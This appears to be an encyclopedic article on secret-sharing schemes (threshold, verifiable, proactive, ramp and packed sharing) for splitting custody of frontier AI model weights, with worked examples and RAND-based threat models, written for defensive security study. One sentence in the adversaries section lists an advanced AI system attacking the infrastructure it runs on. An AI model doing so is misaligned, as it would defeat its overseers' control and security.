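# Secret sharing for split custody of AI model weights: threshold, ramp and weighted schemes

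## The problem of guarding model weights, and the case for splitting custody

Secret sharing is a family of cryptographic methods for dividing a secret among several holders so that only chosen groups of them can rebuild it. It usually protects a short key that an organisation does not want to leave with one person. It can also protect the weights of a frontier AI model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its time), which are a far larger and more expensive secret. Under split custody, the developer, the cloud companies that store and run the model, and outside auditors would each hold a piece of either the weights or the key that decrypts them, so that none of them alone could give the model away.

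Split custody is closely related to "shared model governance", the term *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses for arrangements in which training or running a model requires the agreement of several parties. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple version in which each party holds a different part of the model's parameters. These proposals are meant to give the parties joint control over what a model does. Split custody has the narrower aim of preventing theft, and it need not require unanimity.

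### What there is to steal

A neural network turns an input into an output by combining it with a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security institute, defines a model as the trained artefact, with its architecture and its weights (RUSI (2026)). The architecture is the plan of the computation, a small amount of information that many engineers need to know. The weights are the product of training, which is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and needs only chips to run the model on and the architecture, which the structure of the weights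 may reveal.

Changing a stolen password makes it useless, but nothing a developer does can stop a stolen model from working, and the thief can run it without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. The developer may not even notice the theft, because copying leaves the original in place. RAND counted one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It refers to a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

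The size of the weights helps the defender somewhat. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes. One of the interfaces that RAND suggests for researchers limits output to 400 kilobytes per hour, so extracting 2 terabytes through it would take about 570 years. But a thief could take less data, because models reduced to 4 bits per weight still perform decently. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume 4 bits per weight, which cuts the time to roughly 140 years.

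Weights are also a single digital object, so they can be kept in a particular place, as custody requires. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with the methods and know-how behind a model, which are spread across source code, documents and people's heads, and some of which can be conveyed in a short conversation. Secret sharing does not help protect those methods and know-how.

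### Stored, in transit, in use

Model weights can be stored on disk, in transit over a network (e.g., between data centres), or in use in the memory of the chips that run the model. The protection available differs greatly between these states. Encryption is the standard protection for stored weights and weights in transit, and RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends it for both.

Weights are harder to protect while in use, because an ordinary chip has to calculate with the actual numbers. Some techniques can compute on encrypted or divided data. In secure multiparty computation, for example, several parties jointly compute on data that none of them sees whole. Martic and colleagues offered their own proposal as a more scalable alternative to such techniques. Confidential computing is more practical. It relies on an enclave, hardware that isolates a running program and its memory from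 the machine's operator. The experts whom RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly on its importance, but in mid-2024 RAND still judged it not ready for production on the graphics chips that run large models. The work remains unfinished. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank the field's tasks. Confidential computing for components such as weights ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth.

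Customers expect a commercial model to be online, so its weights are in use nearly all the time. A scheme that protects only the stored files does not protect the weights while they are in transit or in use.

### Four adversaries

The most familiar threat is an outside thief, such as a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service. The thief may get in through a software flaw, a stolen password or a supplier, or by physically entering the building.

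Insiders already have legitimate access, and RAND's experts broadly agreed that they are a significant source of risk. The report explains that recruiting one is easier than people imagine, because the recruiter can hide their identity and tailor the story to the employee's convictions. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast, for example, may believe they are helping to slow it. Gekker and colleagues also list a newer possibility among the problems worth modelling, that of an advanced AI system attacking the infrastructure it runs on.

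A court or a government can order a custodian's management to hand over what it holds, even when the custodian's security works. RAND's taxonomy of attacks includes access that an organisation's own leadership approves, such as a wiretap tool that the FBI used under court authorisation. RAND adds that weights will be much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets on their own soil.

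Split custody creates a new kind of adversary, colluding custodians. They have no direct counterpart in RAND's list, which concerns one organisation guarding its own model. When several organisations hold pieces, enough of them may agree to pool their pieces, and the only obstacle is how many must join.

### How strong the attackers are

RAND's security levels have become the common way to describe this threat. Each level is defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop. SL1 covers amateurs, and SL2 covers professionals making opportunistic attempts. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 covers most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, and SL5 covers the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. A 2024 RAND report concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It also listed 38 attack vectors (distinct ways of getting at weights)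 across all levels of attacker.

The most recent measure is RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026. It turns the middle level into 262 controls, adapted from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology catalogue, to counter 31 highly feasible attack vectors. A developer therefore has about that many routes to close even against attackers well short of a determined state. RAND expects implementation to take six to 12 months. The blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of frontier companies at broadly SL3 already, but that is an opinion, and possibly a generous one, since RAND still expects months of work.

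Split custody would obstruct some of these routes but not others. An attacker could not get a decryption key by bribing one engineer if no engineer could read it. But RAND's 2024 list also includes model extraction and distillation, in which the attacker uses a model's answers to copy the model or its behaviour. Split custody would not prevent these attacks, because the attacker never touches a stored file.

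### From a key to shares of a key

A cipher encrypts the 2 terabytes of stored weights with a data key, here a random string of 256 bits, and the same key decrypts them. A thief without the key would have to search 2^256 possible keys, about 10^77, so the encrypted file is useless. RAND calls for 256-bit encryption from SL2 upwards, with the keys held in a dedicated key management system.

Encrypting the weights means guarding a 32-byte key instead of 2 terabytes, but the key is also much easier to steal. An interface that would need centuries to release the weights could release the key in under a third of a second. Whoever controls the key management system also controls the model.

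Organisations usually respond with rules. At SL3, RAND calls for several people, including a senior executive, to approve every full copy of the weights. It also says nobody should be able to bypass the second approver for changes to security-relevant code, for example by forcing a submission or opening the files directly. These rules are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. With secret sharing, no complete key exists between uses, so there is no approval check that someone could bypass to obtain it.

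A good way to split the 256-bit key between two holders is to draw a second random string of 256 bits, give it to one holder, and give the other the key combined with that string bit by bit (a 1 wherever the two differ, a 0 wherever they agree). Each of these pieces, called a share, looks random and is compatible with every possible key, but the two together recover the key exactly. Cutting the key in half would be worse, because each holder would then know 128 of its 256 bits. The random-string scheme has perfect secrecy, meaning that a group that cannot rebuild the secret learns nothing about it from its shares, however much computing power the group has.

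Two out of two is the simplest case. In general the designers of a scheme decide which groups of custodians can rebuild the secret. The list of those groups is the access structure, and each group on it is an authorised set. The rule may be a plain count, as in Shamir's scheme, the classic construction, where any r custodians suffice; r is then the reconstruction threshold. Or custodians may count unequally, in which case a group is authorised when its total weight reaches r. (This "weight" is a custodian's voting strength and has nothing to do with the weights of the model.)

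### A worked arrangement

Suppose five organisations guard the data key of a frontier model. The developer has weight 3, two cloud providers have weight 2 each, and two auditors have weight 1 each. The total is 9 and the reconstruction threshold is 6.

| Group | Total weight | Can it rebuild the key? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and one cloud provider | 5 | No |
| Developer and both auditors | 5 | No |
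| Both cloud providers and one auditor | 5 | No |
| Developer, one cloud provider, one auditor | 6 | Yes |
| Both cloud providers and both auditors | 6 | Yes |
| Developer and both cloud providers | 7 | Yes |

No two custodians are enough, because the heaviest pair totals only 5. Any one custodian can be lost, because even without the developer the other four total exactly 6. Of the 32 possible groups, counting the empty one, 11 are authorised, namely the groups in the last three rows and every larger group that contains one of them.

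The threshold also determines who can block reconstruction. A coalition of weight 4 can do so, because the remaining custodians have a combined weight of only 5. The developer and one auditor form such a coalition, as do the two cloud providers. Raising the threshold to 9 would make theft as hard as possible, but any custodian, even the smallest auditor, could then destroy access to the model by losing one file.

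### The argument in six premises

The argument for split custody is that a thief who breaks into one or two custodians gets nothing. This argument works only if six premises are all true.

1. No whole copy of the weights, or of the key, exists outside the scheme. Developers keep copies for training, research and several kinds of deployment. At SL2 RAND still tolerates multiple untracked copies inside the organisation's network, provided that its rules apply to them, and only at SL3 does it confine the weights to a few centrally managed locations. A forgotten backup makes the shares irrelevant.

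2. Fewer shares than needed reveal nothing useful. Perfect secrecy guarantees this for a key. If custodians hold parts of the model itself, the word "useful" has to carry much more, since part of a model may be worth having. RAND thought that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities in some architectures, and was unsure whether 1 percent had any value.

3. Shares do not leak. The usual guarantee supposes that the thief learns some shares completely and the others not at all. Real machines can give away a little about what they hold, e.g., through their timing or electromagnetic emissions, and an attacker might collect a few bits from every custodian without ever stealing a whole share.

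4. Custodians are not breached together. Five organisations offer five obstacles only if their failures are reasonably independent. They may well share an operating system, an identity provider or a government. RAND recalls that the 2022 breach of Okta, a company that manages logins, gave the attackers access to 366 other companies, and that the SolarWinds attack reached Microsoft, Intel and Cisco as well as US government departments. A single compromise of that sort could yield a weight of 6 at once.

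5. Enough shares survive. Custodians go bankrupt, fall out with each other and lose files. In the arrangement above, losses of weight 3 are harmless and losses of weight 4 make the key unrecoverable. If every copy of the model is under that key, the model goes with it. No thief gains anything by this, but the developer loses as much as if there had never been a model.

6. The place where the weights are assembled is safe. To run the model somebody has to bring the shares together, decrypt the weights and load them into chips. An enclave can help here, since it can provide attestation, i.e., signed evidence from the hardware of which program it is running, and custodians could release their shares only to a program that they have all approved. How much this is worth depends on the chip. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on graphics chips did not protect against physical attack,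 and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubted that existing AI chips were secure enough against well-resourced states. An attacker who controls the assembling machine needs one breach, whatever the reconstruction threshold.

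## Threshold secret sharing

In a threshold scheme, what a group of custodians can learn about the secret depends only on the group's size. Besides the reconstruction threshold r, such a scheme has a privacy threshold t, which *Considerate Ramp Secret Sharing* (Geil, 2025) defines as the largest number such that no group of t custodians can learn anything about the secret. In a threshold scheme, r = t + 1, so every group can either recover the whole secret or learn nothing about it. A scheme with five custodians and r = 3 is called a "3-of-5" scheme.

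*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With physical locks, every group of five needs its own lock, which none of the five can open but everyone else can. There are 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks. Each scientist has to carry 252 keys, whereas Shamir's method gives each of them one number.

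### Shamir's construction

Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola (or a line, if they lie on one). In general, r points determine exactly one polynomial of degree r − 1 or less, but with only r − 1 points, its value at x = 0 could be anything. Shamir puts the secret at x = 0 and gives each custodian a different point on the rest of the curve.

1. The dealer, i.e., whoever divides the secret, chooses a prime p larger than both the secret s and the number of custodians n. All arithmetic from here on is modulo p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p.
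2. The dealer draws r − 1 random coefficients between 0 and p − 1, with every value equally likely, and uses them to form a polynomial f(x) of degree at most r − 1 whose constant term is s.
3. The dealer privately sends f(1) to custodian 1, f(2) to custodian 2, and so on. Nobody receives f(0), which is the secret.
4. To rebuild the secret, any r custodians pool their shares and calculate f(0).

The last step uses Lagrange interpolation, a formula that gives the value of a polynomial at one point from its values at others. f(0) is a sum of the shares, each multiplied by a coefficient. For custodian i, the coefficient is the product of j / (j − i) over every other custodian j in the group. The coefficient depends only on who is in the group, so anyone can work it out.

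In a 3-of-5 scheme modulo 11 with secret 7, a dealer who draws the coefficients 2 and 5 gets the polynomial f(x) = 7 + 2x + 5x^2.

| Custodian | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of 7 + 2x + 5x^2 | 14 | 31 | 58 | 95 | 142 |
| Share (remainder modulo 11) | 3 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 10 |

If the first three custodians meet, they use the coefficients 3, −3 and 1 to calculate 3·3 − 3·9 + 1·3 = −15, which is 7 modulo 11. Custodians 2, 4 and 5 have the coefficients 10/3, −5 and 8/3. Dividing by 3 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 4, because 3·4 = 12 is 1 modulo 11, so the coefficients become 7, 6 and 10. The sum is 7·9 + 6·7 + 10·10 = 205, which is also 7 modulo 11. Division of this kind always works when the modulus is prime, and mathematicians call such a number system a finite field.

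Sharing a 256-bit data key in one piece requires a field with at least 2^256 elements. The dealer can instead cut the key into blocks and share each block separately. Shamir pointed out that 16-bit arithmetic is enough for up to 64,000 shares, so the dealer could split the key into 16 blocks of 16 bits.

George Blakley independently published a geometric threshold scheme in the same year. With r = 3, each share describes a plane, any three of the planes meet in a single point, and the secret is a coordinate of that point. Shamir described Blakley's scheme as somewhat less efficient than his own. *On secret sharing systems* (Karnin, Greene and Hellman, 1983) later gave a linear scheme that includes Shamir's as a special case and amounts to a version of Blakley's without its element of chance.

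### Why two shares are no help

Suppose a thief steals the shares 3 and 9 from custodians 1 and 2. For every candidate secret, exactly one polynomial would produce these two shares.

| Candidate secret | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of x | 7 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Coefficient of x^2 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
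| Custodian 3's share would be | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The dealer chose one of 121 equally likely pairs of coefficients. For each possible secret, exactly one of those pairs gives the shares 3 and 9, so the chance of seeing them is always 1 in 121. The stolen shares therefore give the thief no new reason to favour one candidate over another. More computing power would not help, because the thief can already list every candidate and the shares do not narrow the list.

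The argument depends on details that are easy to get wrong in software. If the dealer used ordinary whole numbers, the first two shares would be 14 and 31, and with non-negative coefficients only the secrets 1, 3, 5 and 7 would fit. The dealer must also allow the highest coefficient to be zero. If the software required it to be nonzero, the thief could rule out the secret 8, because the polynomial for that candidate is a straight line.

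Nor does the argument cover a few bits leaking from every share, which Nguyen (2026), in *Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing*, analyses.

### Choosing the threshold

The definition allows any r from 1 to n. At r = 1 the polynomial has no random coefficients, so it is the constant 7 and every custodian's share is 7, a copy of the key. This still satisfies the definition of perfect secrecy, but only because the only unauthorised group is the empty one. At r = 5, four custodians together learn nothing about the key, but the key cannot be recovered if even one share is lost.

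In general, a scheme withstands the theft of up to r − 1 shares and the loss of up to n − r. These two numbers add up to n − 1, so with a fixed number of custodians, tolerating one more theft means tolerating one fewer loss. For example, suppose that over some period each of five custodians has a 5 percent chance of having its share stolen and a 5 percent chance of losing it, and that all these events are independent.

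| r | Thefts withstood | Losses withstood | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that the key is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.00003% | 23% |

A single well-guarded safe would have a 5 percent chance of theft and a 5 percent chance of loss. Copying the key to five places makes theft more likely, and requiring all five shares makes loss more likely, but the thresholds in the middle of the table make both less likely than with the safe. Shamir accordingly recommended n = 2r − 1, which for five shares means 3-of-5. The key then survives the destruction of two shares, and a thief who gets two of the remaining three learns nothing. The small percentages hold only if the custodians' failures are independent.

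Shamir's second reason to avoid requiring every share was that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group with conflicting interests. A developer and its auditors may well have such conflicts.

### False shares and dishonest dealers

Shamir's scheme assumes that everyone follows the rules. Suppose custodians 1, 2 and 3 meet to rebuild the secret, but custodian 2 submits 8 instead of its real share, 9. The result is 3·3 − 3·8 + 3 = −12, or 10 modulo 11. The other two cannot tell from the numbers that 10 is wrong. But custodian 2 knows that its share has the coefficient −3, so lowering the share by 1 raised the result by 3. It subtracts 3, and only it has the real secret.

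With a data key, the lie would be discovered when the weights failed to decrypt, but the failure would not show who had lied. Additional shares could identify the liar. If all five custodians submitted shares and one of them lied, only the true polynomial would have degree 2 or less and pass through at least four of the points. The false share would be the point not on it. This check requires more custodians than the threshold, and some may be unavailable.

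The dealer may also cheat. If the dealer had sent custodian 5 a share of 0 instead of 10, custodians 1, 2 and 3 would still get 7, but custodians 2, 4 and 5 would get 6. A developer that wanted only the appearance of split custody could give its auditors worthless shares, and they would find out only when they needed them. Feldman (1987), in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, observes that a dealer's signature on each share would expose custodians who submit false ones. Signatures would not protect against a dealer who signs bad shares.

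His solution, verifiable secret sharing, lets each custodian check its share on arrival without seeing anyone else's. It uses a function that is easy to calculate, hard to reverse, and turns addition into multiplication. Raising a fixed number to a power is such a function. In the example the dealer can use powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat every 11 steps and so match arithmetic modulo 11 in the exponent. The dealer publishes the powers for the three coefficients 7, 2 and 5:

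- 2^7 = 13
- 2^2 = 4
- 2^5 = 9 (all modulo 23)

Custodian 2 raises 2 to the power of its share and gets 2^9 = 6. It then calculates 13 · 4^2 · 9^4 from the published numbers. This product equals 2 to the power 7 + 2·2 + 5·4, which is also 6, so the share is correct. The false share 8 would have given 2^8 = 3 and failed the check. The other custodians can run the same check when custodian 2 later submits its share, so Feldman's method catches dishonest custodians as well as dishonest dealers.

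However, the published numbers weaken the secrecy. Anyone can recover the 7 from 13 by trying powers of 2. With a modulus hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to do this efficiently on an ordinary computer (this is the discrete logarithm problem), but the secret is no longer safe against unlimited computing power, and a large enough quantum computer could solve the problem. This matters because the key has to stay secret for as long as the model is worth stealing, and cryptographers expect 256-bit encryption of the weights themselves to withstand such a computer.

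*Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992) restores perfect secrecy. The dealer draws a second random polynomial and uses it to mask each published number. For every possible secret, exactly one mask would explain the published number for the constant term, so that number reveals nothing about the secret. Protection against a dishonest dealer now depends on the discrete logarithm problem. The dealer can hand out inconsistent shares only by solving it before the last share has gone out, so a later breakthrough would not help the dealer cheat in a completed distribution. Each custodian stores a point on both polynomials, which doubles the length of its share. For a data key, this means only 64 bytes per custodian instead of 32, so Pedersen's version seems the better choice.

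No scheme of this kind can guarantee both secrecy and consistent shares against unlimited computing power. Pedersen's proof starts by supposing that even a dealer with unlimited computing power cannot produce inconsistent shares. Then every share that would pass custodian r's check must lead to the same secret. With unlimited computing power, the other r − 1 custodians can run that check on candidate shares until one passes, combine it with their own shares, and rebuild the secret without custodian r.

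Most work on verifiable sharing assumes an honest majority, mainly because this prevents a dishonest recipient from blocking the distribution. *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* gives a variant, with a formal proof, for groups without an honest majority. In a 3-of-5 scheme, a dishonest majority could reconstruct the key, so the variant matters only at higher thresholds such as 4-of-5.

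### Refreshing the shares

The shares in the example never expire. A thief who breaks into custodian 1 this year, custodian 2 in three years and custodian 3 in six will have the secret, even if each custodian discovers and repairs its breach within a day. A new data key would not help if the thief had already copied the encrypted weights, because the old key would still decrypt that copy.

The remedy, which Shamir mentioned in 1979, is to choose a new polynomial with the same constant term. This gives every custodian a new share of the same secret, and shares from different polynomials cannot be combined to recover it. In *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995), Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues showed how custodians can do this regularly without a dealer and without assembling the secret. The custodians add a random polynomial whose constant term is zero to the existing one. In the example, suppose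 the added polynomial is 4x + 3x^2.

| Custodian | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 3 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Value of 4x + 3x^2 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| New share | 10 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 6 |

The new shares lie on 7 + 6x + 8x^2. The first three custodians calculate 3·10 − 3·7 + 9 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11, so the secret is unchanged. A thief who stole the shares of custodians 1 and 2 before the refresh and custodian 3's share afterwards would calculate 3·3 − 3·9 + 9 = −9, which is 2 modulo 11. The three stolen shares are compatible with every possible secret.

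If a single custodian chose the added polynomial, a thief who had compromised that custodian could use it to convert old shares into new ones. In the protocol of Herzberg and colleagues, each custodian therefore draws a random polynomial with constant term zero and privately sends every other custodian the polynomial's value at the recipient's point. Each custodian adds the values it receives to its old share, then erases the old share. The sum of the polynomials is unpredictable as long as at least one honest custodian's polynomial stays hidden.

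A saboteur could contribute a polynomial with a nonzero constant term. A constant term of 1 would turn the secret from 7 into 8 and leave the weights encrypted under a key that nobody has. The full protocol adds Feldman's check to prevent this. The contributor publishes powers for the coefficients of x and x^2 but none for the constant term, so the check passes only if that term is zero.

The same approach can replace a lost share. Suppose custodian 4's disk fails after the refresh. If three others sent it their shares unchanged, custodian 4 could rebuild the whole secret, so they first add random polynomials that are zero at x = 4 instead of at x = 0. The resulting curve has the right height at custodian 4's point and a random height everywhere else, so custodian 4 recovers its share, 5, and learns nothing more. The custodians can therefore repair losses one at a time, before they lose the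 n − r + 1 shares that would destroy the key.

The protection holds only if the thief controls fewer than half of the custodians in any one period. A custodian the thief controls during a refresh counts towards the periods before and after it. The custodians must destroy every copy of their old shares, because three backup tapes from the same year would be enough to rebuild the secret. They also need a common clock and a channel on which every message reaches everyone. An attacker could interfere with both by flooding the network, so *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, presents a refresh that works without assumptions about timing.

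If these conditions hold, a thief has to breach r custodians within one period. In Herzberg and colleagues' example, refreshing the shares of a five-year secret every week cuts the time available from five years to one week. How much this lowers the risk over a decade depends on how often custodians are breached and how quickly they recover. Refreshing doesn't protect against a thief who takes three shares in the same week or who already has the key.

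### The length of a share

In the example, the secret and each share are numbers modulo 11, so they are the same length. In any threshold scheme with perfect secrecy, each share must be at least as long as the secret. The proof has four steps.

1. Let the secret have M possible values, and consider any r − 1 custodians together with one more, whom we can call Carol.
2. Fix the shares that the r − 1 custodians hold. By perfect secrecy, all M values of the secret are still possible.
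3. Carol's share completes the group, so the r shares together determine the secret. Two different secrets therefore require two different shares for Carol.
4. Carol's share must then have at least M possible values, and it takes as many bits to write down as the secret does.

The table of candidate secrets shows this, because each of the 11 candidates required a different share for custodian 3. Lin, Cheraghchi and colleagues note in *Secret Sharing with Binary Shares* (2018) that Shamir's scheme meets the bound exactly. They compare this kind of limit to the one-time pad, a cipher that is perfectly secure but needs a random key as long as the message. The two-holder scheme that combines a key with a random string is a one-time pad, with one holder keeping the pad and the other the encrypted message.

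The bound hardly matters for a data key, since five 32-byte shares total 160 bytes. If the custodians share the weights of a 2-terabyte model instead, each of the five has to store at least 2 terabytes, or 10 terabytes in all, and the dealer in a 3-of-5 scheme also needs 4 terabytes of random numbers. Compressing the weights first would shorten the shares, but each share would still have to be at least as long as the compressed weights. A scheme with shorter shares has to let some groups below the reconstruction threshold learn part of the secret.

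## Ramp secret sharing

In a ramp scheme, any t shares reveal nothing about the secret and any r shares recover it, where r is greater than t + 1. A group of intermediate size may learn part of the secret, but the shares can be shorter than in a threshold scheme. Blakley and Meadows introduced ramp schemes in 1984, and Yamamoto's paper on them appeared in English in 1986.

*Optimal Ramp Schemes and Related Combinatorial Objects* (Stinson, 2017) also describes a version without perfect secrecy, in which t shares can't rule out any secret but can make some more likely than others. That would not protect model weights well enough, because a thief with t shares could try the most likely candidates first.

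### How much shorter the shares can be

Stinson shows that the proof that threshold schemes need shares as long as the secret can be adapted to ramp schemes by replacing Carol with r − t newcomers. Different secrets then require different combinations of the newcomers' shares. If each share has v possible values, there are v^(r − t) combinations, so the secret can have at most that many values.

Each share must therefore be at least 1/(r − t) as long as the secret. Shamir's construction reaches this limit if the dealer cuts the secret into r − t equal blocks, uses them as the first r − t coefficients of the polynomial, and draws the other t at random. A share is still a single value of the polynomial, so it is only as long as one block. Any r custodians can recover all the coefficients.

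For 2 terabytes of weights, five custodians and r = 3, the dealer has three options.

| Privacy threshold t | Length of each share | Total stored | Random numbers needed | Data three custodians must bring together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 TB | 10 TB | 4 TB | 6 TB |
| 1 | 1 TB | 5 TB | 1 TB | 3 TB |
| 0 | 0.67 TB | 3.3 TB | none | 2 TB |

With t = 2, this is the ordinary threshold scheme. With t = 0, the polynomial has no random coefficients, so the shares protect only against loss, which is enough if the dealer has already encrypted the file.

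A scheme with n custodians reveals nothing if t shares are stolen, survives the loss of n − r shares, and divides the length of the shares by r − t. These three numbers always add up to n, so shorter shares mean less secrecy or less durability. To halve the shares, the dealer can lower t from 2 to 1, as in the table, or leave t at 2 and raise r to 4. If the dealer raises r, any two custodians still learn nothing, but the weights survive the loss of only one share.

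For a single model the saving is probably not worth much, because five terabytes of disk cost almost nothing compared with the tens of millions of dollars spent on training. The saving matters more to a developer that often shares new versions of its weights or has to move the shares quickly.

Large shares also give a custodian a reason to delete data that nobody reads. *Multi-prover Proof-of-Retrievability* (Paterson, Stinson and Upadhyay, 2016) stores a file on several cloud servers as ramp shares and adds an audit. The client keeps a private fingerprint and sends each server challenges that the server can answer reliably only if it still has its data. If r servers answer well enough, the client can recover the file. The servers must not communicate during the audit, because otherwise one server could store everything and answer for the rest.

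A gap between the thresholds can serve purposes other than storage. Arzaki, Esgin and colleagues (2026), in *SEC*, accept a gap to keep the numbers in the shares small, which some post-quantum signature schemes need. With 60 participants, their privacy threshold is 6, and a random group needs 46 members to recover the secret at least 99 percent of the time. Even against a group holding only six shares, privacy depends on a computational assumption, so the scheme does not offer perfect secrecy.

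### What a group between the thresholds learns

Entropy measures, in bits, a thief's uncertainty about the secret. If M values are equally likely, the entropy is log2 M, so a random 2-terabyte file has an entropy of 2 terabytes. Suppose m custodians pool their shares in the polynomial scheme, where m is between t and r.

1. Each share gives the group one equation. It contains the r − t unknown blocks and the t unknown random coefficients, all multiplied by numbers that everyone knows.
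2. The m equations are independent, i.e., none of them follows from the others.
3. The group is interested only in the blocks, so it combines the equations to cancel the random coefficients. Cancelling t coefficients uses up t equations.
4. This leaves m − t equations about the blocks alone. Each of them divides the number of possible secrets by the number of values a block can take, so it lowers the entropy by the length of one block.

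The remaining entropy is therefore (r − m)/(r − t) of the original. Iwamoto and Yamamoto (2018) define a ramp scheme by this property in *Strongly Secure Ramp Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures*. With t = 1 and r = 3, the remaining uncertainty is the full 2 terabytes for one custodian, 1 terabyte for two together, and none for three. With t = 0 and the same r, a single custodian learns 0.67 terabytes.

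The same count works for every linear scheme, meaning one in which each share is a sum of multiples of the blocks and the random numbers. Geil's general rule is to take the number of independent equations in the group's shares and subtract the number that would remain independent if all the blocks were zero. The result is a whole number of blocks and does not depend on which secret the dealer shared. In the polynomial scheme it depends only on the group's size, but in other linear schemes it can also depend on who is in the group.

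### A leak modulo 7

Entropy measures how much of the secret a group has learned, but not which part. For example, suppose a scheme modulo 7 has t = 1 and r = 3, and the secret consists of the blocks a0 = 2 and a1 = 5. If the dealer draws the random coefficient c = 3, the polynomial is 2 + 5x + 3x^2.

| Custodian | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of 2 + 5x + 3x^2 | 10 | 24 | 44 | 70 | 102 |
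| Share (remainder modulo 7) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

A single share reveals nothing about the secret, because for each of the 49 possible secrets, exactly one value of c would have given custodian 3 a share of 2. The same holds for the other custodians' shares.

Custodians 3 and 4, however, can pool their shares. Their equations contain 3^2 = 9 and 4^2 = 16, and both of these are 2 modulo 7:

- a0 + 3·a1 + 2c = 2
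- a0 + 4·a1 + 2c = 0

Subtracting the upper equation from the lower one cancels a0 and c, leaving a1 = −2, which is 5 modulo 7. The two custodians now know one block exactly but nothing about the other.

Custodians 2 and 5 can do the same, because 2^2 and 5^2 are both 4 modulo 7. The other eight pairs learn the same amount in terms of entropy, since every pair narrows the 49 possible secrets down to 7, but they learn only a relation between the blocks. For example, custodians 1 and 2 find that 4·a0 + 5·a1 = 5, which leaves every value of a0 and every value of a1 possible.

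If the blocks were the two halves of a model's weights, custodians 3 and 4 could together read half of the model. An auditor told only that two custodians learn "half the information" might not expect this.

The leak occurs because 3 and 4 add up to 7, which makes their squares equal modulo 7. With custodians numbered 1 to 5, any prime of 11 or more prevents it, since no two of these numbers add up to the prime. At higher thresholds, other combinations of custodians can leak. Iwamoto and Yamamoto give an example with t = 2, r = 4 and arithmetic modulo 17, in which custodians 3, 6 and 15 can calculate a whole block but custodians 1, 2 and 3 cannot. A dealer who uses the blocks as coefficients therefore has to check every group of intermediate size.

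### Packed sharing

Franklin and Yung's packed sharing, from 1992, stores the blocks as values of the polynomial rather than as its coefficients. In the example, the dealer puts a0 = 2 at x = 0 and a1 = 5 at x = 6, which is not assigned to any custodian, then draws a third value at random, say 3 at x = 1. These three points determine the polynomial 2 + 6x + 2x^2, and the five custodians receive the shares 3, 1, 3, 2 and 5.

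Custodians 3 and 4 now hold the shares 3 and 2. For each guess at a0, they can find the one polynomial that fits the guess and their two shares and calculate its value at x = 6. The table compares the result with what the same two custodians could conclude when the blocks were coefficients.

| If a0 is | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 must be (blocks as coefficients) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
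| a1 must be (packed sharing) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

In both cases seven secrets remain, but with packed sharing every value of a1 appears once, so the custodians know neither block.

This is true of every pair. If two different guesses at a0 led to the same a1, two different polynomials would agree at x = 6 and at both custodians' points. That is impossible because three points determine a polynomial of degree 2 or less.

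The blocks are in effect the shares of two imaginary custodians, numbered 0 and 6. The scheme therefore needs a different point for each custodian and each block, and this example uses all seven available numbers. Stinson shows that a very small number system may not have enough points. Modulo 3, for instance, three custodians can have a ramp scheme with t = 1, r = 3 and shares of the minimum length, but no such scheme can protect the individual blocks from every pair of custodians. With 16-bit blocks there are 65,536 points, which is more than enough for five custodians.

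### Strong and weak ramp schemes

Yamamoto called a ramp scheme strong if it protects the individual blocks in this way, and weak if it does not. In a strong scheme, any m custodians, where t ≤ m < r, learn nothing about any r − m blocks taken together. For example, if t = 1 and r = 5, the secret has four blocks. Three custodians learn two blocks' worth of information about the whole secret, but nothing about any given pair of blocks.

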